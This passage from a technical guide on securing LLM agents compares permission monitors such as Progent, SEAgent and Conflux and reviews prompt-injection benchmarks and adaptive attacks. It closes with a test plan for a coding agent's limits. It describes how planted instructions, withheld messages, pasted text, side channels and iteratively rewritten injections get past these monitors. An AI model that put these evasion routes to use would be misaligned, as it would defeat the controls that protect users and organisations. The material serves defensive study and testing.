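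*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions, and may relax the limits if the model fails to do so. The solver protects against this only if the approver refuses updates that wrongly expand permissions. People are poor at answering frequent permission prompts, but only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, so a reviewer would be more likely to consider each one carefully.

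Progent is also easier to adopt than CaMeL or FIDES. Users can route an existing agent's connections through a proxy that applies the rules. The proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent, so Progent isn't always invoked in this setup. Developers can cover those tools by adding a few lines to the agent's code.

### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy governs every program, and the people who run the programs can't waive it. SELinux is a well-known system of this kind for Linux, and Ji and colleagues modeled SEAgent on it in January 2026.

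SEAgent gives each tool five labels. They describe what the tool acts on (local data, outside services or physical objects), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effect is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are private. As the agent works, the harness builds a graph with an arrow for each flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, the monitor searches the graph for forbidden paths.

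One rule in Ji and colleagues' tests forbids any path from an external source of unfiltered content to a moderate- or high-sensitivity tool that writes or executes. If the tool that fetches Ben's report is labeled "external" and "unfiltered", the rule blocks both the deletion and Ava's update. If the company labels the tool trusted, the rule blocks neither. The label applies to the whole tool, so the rule treats every author's reports the same way.

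The graph is most useful when several agents work together. In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, a browser agent from an unverified source asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door. The trusted agent has permission to unlock it, but the monitor refuses because the graph traces the request back to the browser agent.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero, and checking its policies took less than 0.01 seconds on average. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the rules would block. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked 5.13% of tasks that needed three or more tools and none of the simpler ones.

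The false alarms occurred in only two tasks, and in both the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues reply that a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would also remove the protection against malicious edits.

SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Progent refuses it. An owner who forgets to write a rule is therefore less safe with SEAgent.

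### Checking everyone who influenced the action

The recommended identity setup never gives an agent more permissions than the person it works for. Conflux applies the same limit to everyone whose text the agent has used. It allows an action only if every principal who influenced the action has permission to take it.

Let $D(e,a)$ be the set of principals whose recorded information reached the action $a$ in a run $e$ of the agent. It includes whoever supplied the arguments that matter for authority, such as the status in Ava's task. Let $P(u,a)$ mean that the organisation's access-control system currently allows principal $u$ to take action $a$. The monitor permits $a$ only if it knows every member of $D(e,a)$, the set isn't empty, and

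$$\forall u \in D(e,a):\; P(u,a).$$

Ava influences the update because she asked for it, and Ben influences it because his report supplies the status. The table shows the monitor's decisions in several cases, assuming Ava is allowed to update and delete records.

| Who influenced the action | Proposed action | Permissions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava and Ben | Update the status | Both may do this | Allow |
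| Ava and Ben | Update the status | Ben may not | Refuse, even if his report is correct |
| Ava and Ben | Delete the record | Ben may not | Refuse |
| Ava, Ben and a stranger whose text Ben copied | Update the status | The stranger may not | Refuse |

If Ben has permission to update records, a false status still goes through. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't count this as privilege escalation, because Ben could have entered it himself. At Tymshare, the same rule would have protected the billing records, since the user who supplied the file name didn't have permission to change them.

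The designs handle the two attacks on Ava's task differently, but none of them can distinguish a true status report from a false one that looks the same, so any design that lets the true report through also lets the false one through.

| Design | Planted instruction to delete the record | Status from the report, true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL | Has no effect on the plan | Goes through unless a policy restricts its source |
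| FIDES | Never reaches the planning model while the report stays in a variable | Goes through if the policy accepts an untrusted choice from a short list |
| Progent | No rule allows the deletion | Goes through if it fits the rule |
| SEAgent | Blocked if the report tool has the label "unfiltered" | Blocked under the same condition |
| Conflux | Blocked unless Ben may delete records | Goes through if Ben may update records |

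### Why the text alone is not enough

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a monitor needs information from outside the text. Their proof compares two runs of an agent whose defence bases its decision only on the user's request and the text the model receives, and always makes the same decision for the same input.

1. In the first run, Ben wrote the report, and he has permission to take the proposed action.
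2. In the second run, an attacker without that permission wrote a report with exactly the same words. Ava's request is also the same.
3. The defence receives identical input in both runs, so it has to make the same decision.
4. If it allows the action, it allows an unauthorised action in the second run. If it refuses, it refuses an authorised action in the first.

The two runs differ in who wrote the report, and that information isn't in the text. A better model wouldn't help, because the argument holds however capable the defence is.

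Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say it is impossible to guarantee that the defence never admits an unauthorised action. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that no such defence can block every unauthorised action and still allow the authorised ones. A defence that refuses everything prevents privilege escalation, as they point out, but it is useless.

They also show that permissions alone aren't enough to complete a task. If Ava may both update and delete the record, the access-control system has no information about which she wants, so the model has to infer it from her request. The model can therefore propose actions, while the monitor decides which may take effect.

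### What the guarantee assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an agent under Conflux's rule can't escalate privileges if five assumptions hold.

- Every action with an outside effect goes through the monitor.
- The authorship records include everyone who influenced the action. This covers whoever affected the choice of tool, recipient or next step, and anyone who controlled which messages reached the model. When someone copies text into a new document, the original authors stay on the record.
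- The running software applies the rule exactly as they define it.
- The action that takes effect is the one the monitor checked, and permissions can't change between the last check and the action.
- The set of influencing principals is known and contains at least one person or agent.

The theorem covers which kinds of action the agent takes, but not every detail. For instance, permission to make payments doesn't mean a particular amount is safe. Conflux separately checks arguments, who may read information, and consent, but the theorem doesn't cover messages or data theft.

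The evidence so far doesn't show how well Conflux works in practice. In its AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data, so the runs didn't test whether the monitor blocks harmful actions that change anything or allows useful ones. Other tests searched small formal models for violations, but the reference model in one set has only one principal and one action, so it can't represent Ava and Ben together.

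### Wrong authors and pasted text

All of these designs depend on correct information about where text came from. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES treats text as trusted if its label is forgotten, so one oversight can remove the protection. Conflux refuses to act when it doesn't know who wrote the text, which is safer but makes tasks fail when the records have gaps.

A record can correctly name the author of a message and still leave out someone who influenced what the agent read. Suppose Ben sends a message saying that the customer's problem is resolved, then another saying that it has come back, and an attacker controls the server that relays his messages. The attacker delivers the first and holds back the second. The record names only Ben, though the attacker decided which of his messages the agent would read. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe this kind of attack and accept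 that their theorem doesn't apply to it.

Users can also defeat the records accidentally. If Ava pastes Ben's report into her request instead of letting the agent fetch it, the privileged model in the dual-LLM pattern reads the report directly. FIDES treats the pasted text as trusted by default, Progent writes its first policy from it, and Conflux may record Ava as its only author. An instruction planted in the report would then have all of Ava's authority. Narisetty and colleagues note that Willison raised this problem with his own dual-LLM pattern.

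The designers mostly assume that the user's request is safe. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that user mistakes can undermine Progent's guarantee, and offer fixed policies as a partial remedy. A company can forbid its agents from ever deleting customer records, and no policy a model writes later can override the ban. The ban would protect the record even if Ava pasted the wrong text.

### Leaks through the order of actions

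Labels follow data that the agent copies, but an agent can reveal a secret without copying it. For example, if the agent opens a public web page only when a customer's confidential status is "open", the page's owner learns the status from the visit, even though the request contains no private data.

FIDES blocks direct copying of secret information but doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Web browsers and some phone security tools make the same compromise. Costa and colleagues argue that a rule against all indirect leaks would, in effect, forbid any action visible to outsiders once the agent had read anything secret. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their own system. Conflux doesn't limit what someone can infer from timing, error messages or the order of outputs.

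Such leaks matter most when the secret is a single yes or no, such as whether a company has agreed to be bought.

### Who writes the policy

Someone has to translate what an organisation wants into rules, and who does this depends on the design. In CaMeL, a developer writes the policies as Python functions. FIDES needs labels for its data sources and a policy for its tools. For SEAgent's tests, Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels and people correct them. People had to correct the labels for 74 tools on AgentDojo alone.

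Progent avoids this work by having a model write the rules, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to meet the requirement that people can verify the monitor. Although the part that enforces the rules is small and predictable, the rules may be wrong. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the attacker's tool had a name and description similar to those of a tool the task needed, and the model allowed it. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell such tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust. Using that knowledge, they wrote rules by hand that reduced the attack success rate to zero.

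Conflux uses the access-control system the organisation already has, so nobody has to learn a new policy language, and if Ben loses a permission, his reports lose it too. But the existing permissions may be too broad. A company may have let all its staff delete records because it trusted them not to do so by accident. Under Conflux, text in any of their reports could then lead Ava's agent to delete a record. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt rightly reply that whether a policy expresses what an organisation intends is a separate question from whether the monitor enforces it, but the owner of an agent needs both a policy that matches the intent and a monitor that enforces it.

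### Useful work that the monitor blocks

Conflux will probably block a lot of useful work when an agent reads text from outsiders. Once the agent has read a web page, for example, it is allowed to do only what the page's author could do in the company's systems, which is normally nothing.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order in which the agent reads and acts. If Ava wants one record updated from her own notes and another from Ben's report, the agent should finish the first update before it opens the report. The agent can also read an outsider's document in a separate run whose results don't reach the main one. Neither method helps when a single action needs information from someone who lacks permission. Ava might then reasonably want to vouch for Ben's report, but Conflux doesn't yet let her delegate her permission while the agent is running.

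Better records of authorship can also reduce unnecessary refusals. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording authorship in 351 simulated cases, including 208 that an agent could complete safely and 48 that were open to attack.

| Who counts as an influence | Average number of principals | Safe tasks allowed | Vulnerable cases left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
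| Everyone who could have written the text | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Only those who verifiably contributed | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The monitor blocked 35 safe tasks when it counted everyone who could have edited a document, and none when it used a verified edit history. The cases are symbolic and involve no language model, so the 35 isn't an estimate of how often a real agent would be blocked. But the comparison is a good reason for a company to keep reliable edit histories before it introduces this kind of monitor.

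Some conflict between safety and usefulness will remain. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees". They recommend asking what useful agents people can build today that resist prompt injection. Ava's task suits such an agent because it needs one fact from the report and makes one kind of change, but a request to read the inbox and deal with whatever comes up is too open-ended.

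### Agents that click through screens

A monitor can check a call such as "update this customer's status to resolved" because the call names the action and its arguments. An agent that operates a computer through its screen issues commands more like "click at this position". The same click may save a record in one window and delete it in another, and the monitor can't tell which from the coordinates.

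Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't handle agents that work by clicking on a screen. They suggest that a future policy could confine clicks to a region of the screen, such as one application's window. That would keep the agent out of other programs, but it couldn't allow the save button while blocking the delete button beside it.

For now, an owner can put the permission check in the service behind the screen. When the agent clicks "delete", the application sends a request to the customer database, which can refuse it if the agent's account lacks permission to delete. This limits every kind of agent, but the database can't determine whose text led to the click. If a task needs that distinction, the agent should use a tool with named actions instead of the screen.

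## Testing whether the limits hold

Cline believed it had revoked every exposed credential, but about a week later someone used the one it had missed to publish a release. An owner can be similarly wrong about any limit on an agent, so the last step is to test the deployment.

### Three questions that need different tests

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt distinguish three questions and warn that no test for one can answer another.

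| Question | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model resist known attacks? | Run the agent against a collection of planted instructions | Whether the limits would hold if the model gave in |
| Does the enforcement work whatever the model does? | Try forbidden actions without relying on the model to propose them | Whether the policy it enforces is the right one |
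| Does the access policy match what the owner intended? | Compare the permissions in force with a list of what they should be | Whether the software enforces them |

If a coding agent that should never merge its own changes ignores 500 planted instructions to merge, that is evidence about the model. It doesn't show whether the code host would have blocked a merge, because the agent never requested one. A script that requests a merge with the agent's credential tests the host directly. But even if the host enforces its policy correctly, the policy may be wrong. For example, it may block merges to the main branch but allow them to a release branch that someone forgot to protect.

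To answer the second question, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built a program that replaces the language model with a simulated opponent that can propose any well-formed action. The program checks every sequence of actions up to a set length for one that breaks the rule. Within that length, the result holds for any model. But the program checks a formal description of the defence, and the running software may differ from it.

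They also prove that no finite number of trials can establish that a defence will always work. A tester would have to give the same verdict to two defences that behaved identically in every trial, even if they would differ in the next one. A claim about all future behaviour therefore has to be based on the design, with tests to check that the software follows it.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

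Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one, but they used a lot of computing power and some human help. Ma, Li and colleagues show in *AutoDojo* (2026) that an attacker with far fewer resources can do considerable damage. They give a language model a ranked list of the planted texts tried so far. The model suggests why some failed and writes a new one, and the process repeats six times. The attacker learns only whether each text worked and doesn't know which defence the agent uses.

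With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but after six rounds of rewriting, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Five defences had kept the standard attack's success rate low on this model, and rewriting helped against all of them except Progent, where the rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

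A defence can also look good because the model it protects already resists attacks. The standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence tested on that model would have scored nearly perfectly. A tester should always also run the same attacks with the defence switched off.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. Some requests specify everything, some name the action but leave details such as the amount to a file, and some leave even the action open ("do all the tasks on my to-do list"). On the undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with an open action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two more precise groups. Against PIGuard, the rewritten attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the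 action was open and 17.3% when the request specified everything. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a page lists, the attacker's text can pass as one more item on the list. Tests that use only precise requests will underestimate the risk to people who write vague ones.

### An adaptive test of Progent

The language model that writes Progent's rules is the obvious part to attack, because it can revise them after reading untrusted text. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried to mislead this model with planted text that presented a harmful action as a routine step somebody had already authorised.

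They ran the agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had the same model write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and combined them with all of that suite's attack goals. They repeated the study three times. The table shows average attack success rates, and its last two columns show the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack.

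| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the text sound routine to the model that writes the rules also made it less forceful to the agent. If so, the attack's weakness may explain the 2.6% as much as the defence does.

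The banking results are the best evidence for Progent. Attack success fell by nine-tenths under the standard attack, while the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, the agent also completed less than half as much of its ordinary work, so some attacks may have failed only because Progent blocked too much. The office suite can't show whether Progent works, because the attacks failed there even without a defence. The model could achieve only three of that suite's six attack goals when the researchers asked for them directly. Without the office suite, the three means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

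Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The study tested one weak model with one hand-written attack template, and no attacks that a program had optimised against the defence. The researchers did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only tools Progent had already allowed, which they name as the next experiment. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle. Still, Progent's developers had found similar rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, and AutoDojo's optimised attacks gained little against Progent.

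### Tasks that change along the way

A defence can prevent every attack by stopping the agent from working. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo doesn't expose this problem well, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it sees something new. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore interferes with few tasks. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence that makes the agent ignore all outside instructions also interferes with few tasks.

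AgentDyn has 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Each requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining them with attack goals gives 560 test cases. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
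|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score is uninformative here, because an agent that did nothing would get the same score. CaMeL fixes its plan at the start, so it can't add a step when a later page requires one. Progent can revise its rules, but it often assigned the wrong permissions when it had more tools to choose from, and the errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT, which derives limits from an initial plan and has a model judge departures from it, kept about half of GPT-4o's usefulness.

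In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, Progent lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, it lowered the rate by more than 46 points with GPT-4o and about 27 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An owner can't predict from a published benchmark how much such a defence will lower an agent's completion rate, and has to measure it on the agent's real work.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and the benchmark is mainly a test of usefulness. They also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so the results may understate how well these defences work when a user is available to approve a blocked step.

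### A test plan for a coding agent

In OpenAI's example, a coding agent may fix a parser bug and open a draft pull request but may not merge or deploy the change. The plan below tests those limits on a copy of the repository. It uses a harmless test package that creates a marker file when it runs and an outside server that records anything it receives.

| Boundary | Event that should trigger it | Evidence that it fired | Effect that would mean it failed |
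|---|---|---|---|
| Repository access | A request for a second private repository | The host's log shows a refusal for this agent and task | The agent receives the second repository's code |
| Dependencies | An attempt to install the test package | The package registry or its proxy logs a refusal | The marker file appears |
| Security tests | A draft that disables a security test | A required check fails, and the host won't accept a merge | The host would accept the draft without the test |
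| Merging | A request to merge the draft | The host logs a refusal | A protected branch changes |
| Deployment | A request to deploy the code | The deployment service logs a refusal | A new version starts running |
| Outbound network | A connection to the tester's server | The network log shows a blocked connection | The server receives something |
| The agent's own limits | An attempt to edit its sandbox or approval settings | The operating system returns a permission error | The settings change |
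| Revocation | Reuse of the task's credentials after the owner revokes them | Every service refuses them | Any request succeeds |

The tester goes through the table twice. In the first pass, a script inside the agent's runtime makes each forbidden request with the agent's own credentials. A model might become suspicious and refuse to make some of these requests, so using a script ensures that every boundary is tested. In the second pass, the model works on the parser bug in a repository that contains planted instructions. This pass shows how often the model attempts something forbidden, and may reveal routes that the script's author didn't think of.

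#### Attempts and completed effects

OpenAI distinguishes an attempted action, such as a harmful change in a draft, from a completed effect, such as that change reaching production. For each run, a tester should therefore record whether the model attempted the action, whether a boundary blocked it, and whether the effect occurred anyway. A run with no attempt is favorable evidence about the model, but it doesn't test the boundary.

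Some actions can do harm as soon as an agent attempts them. A package can run code during installation, so checking the draft afterwards is too late. Data that reaches an outside server has leaked, even if the agent's next step fails. Limits on such actions have to work before the actions take effect.

A log entry showing that one route was blocked isn't enough evidence, because the data may have left by another. The tester should also check the systems where the harm would appear, such as the outside server and the protected branches. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of evidence in a benchmark of agents that work through a shell. A model read the record of each run and judged whether planted text had influenced what the agent did, while a program checked the container for traces of the attack before shutting it down. On average across 19 models, the judge counted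 19.6% of attacks as successful and the program counted 15.4%. Runs where the two disagree are worth examining more closely, because the judge may have counted an attempt that had no effect, or the program may have missed an effect it wasn't written to find.

Connecting an attempt to its effect requires logs that link several systems. OpenAI's minimum is a record of who started the work, which agent performed it and under which task, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approval or refusal, and the result. The log can leave out sensitive content if its references to these items are complete.

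#### Checking the test itself

A test shows that a limit works only if the test would fail without that limit. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt check their formal results by weakening one rule at a time. If the property still holds after every such change, the result doesn't show that the defence enforces it. A tester can similarly turn off the network block in the copied environment and run the script again. The outside server should now receive the test message. If it doesn't, the earlier clean result may have come from a mistyped address.

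Testing should also confirm that the agent can do its legitimate work, which is to read the code, run the approved tests and open a draft that fixes the bug.

#### Auditing the policy

For the third question, someone who knows what the repository is for should list the actions the agent may take, without first looking at the current settings. The tester then compares that list with the permissions in force, including those the agent's account gets through a group or an exemption. At PocketOS, this comparison could have revealed, without an attack test, that a token meant for web domains could also delete storage volumes.

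OpenAI also recommends practising incident response before giving an agent broad autonomy. Its suggested drills simulate a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. A drill can show whether the people on duty know how to stop the agent and revoke its credentials.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an attack has a true success rate $p$ and the tester runs $n$ independent trials. The chance that none succeeds is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

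$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%, so there could still be about 300 successes in 10,000 similar exposures. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and similar to what the agent will meet in use. Testing one planted text 100 times provides good evidence about that text but very little about others. If all the tests use precise requests, the bound doesn't cover open-ended ones, such as a user telling the agent to deal with whatever is in the issue tracker.

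The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. None of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against PIGuard, which would have produced a reassuring bound, but six rounds of rewriting the attacks were enough to make that bound irrelevant. An adaptive test estimates the risk better, but only for attackers with about the same skill and budget as the tester.

The number $n$ should include only trials that tested the limit in question. Suppose that over 200 runs the model tries to merge 12 times and the host refuses every time. The 200 runs are evidence about the whole deployment under those attacks, but only 12 trials tested the host's refusal, so the exact bound for it is 22%.

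For a fixed rule, though, repeating the same request is not very useful, because a host that refuses a merge request once will normally refuse an identical one tomorrow. The tester learns more by trying every available route to the same effect a few times than by trying one route 1,000 times. These routes might include the web interface, the API, an automatic merge setting and a direct push to the branch.

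### When to test again

A test result applies to the deployment as it was when tested. OpenAI advises a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. A change of model is another good reason for a review.

- **New tools, or new actions in an existing tool.** Test each new action and its combinations with what the agent already has. A read-only tool may provide the missing route out for private data.
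- **New data.** Find out who can write to the new source and repeat the attack tests with text planted there. If the data is sensitive, repeat the network tests too.
- **A new model.** Repeat the attacks and the ordinary tasks. The scripted tests remain valid where enforcement doesn't depend on a model, but not where a model writes the rules, as in Progent, or approves the actions.
- **More autonomy.** If a person used to approve an action, repeat every test that passed because that person refused. The agent may also need tests on longer tasks, since it will now do more before anyone looks at the result.
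- **A new execution environment.** Moving an agent from a laptop to a cloud server changes which files, credentials and network addresses it can reach, so all the scripted tests need repeating.

Some changes happen without the owner's knowledge. A plugin may update itself overnight, or an administrator may add the agent's account to a group with wider permissions. The scripted tests don't need a model and take few resources to run, so the owner can schedule them daily and suspend the agent if a forbidden request succeeds.
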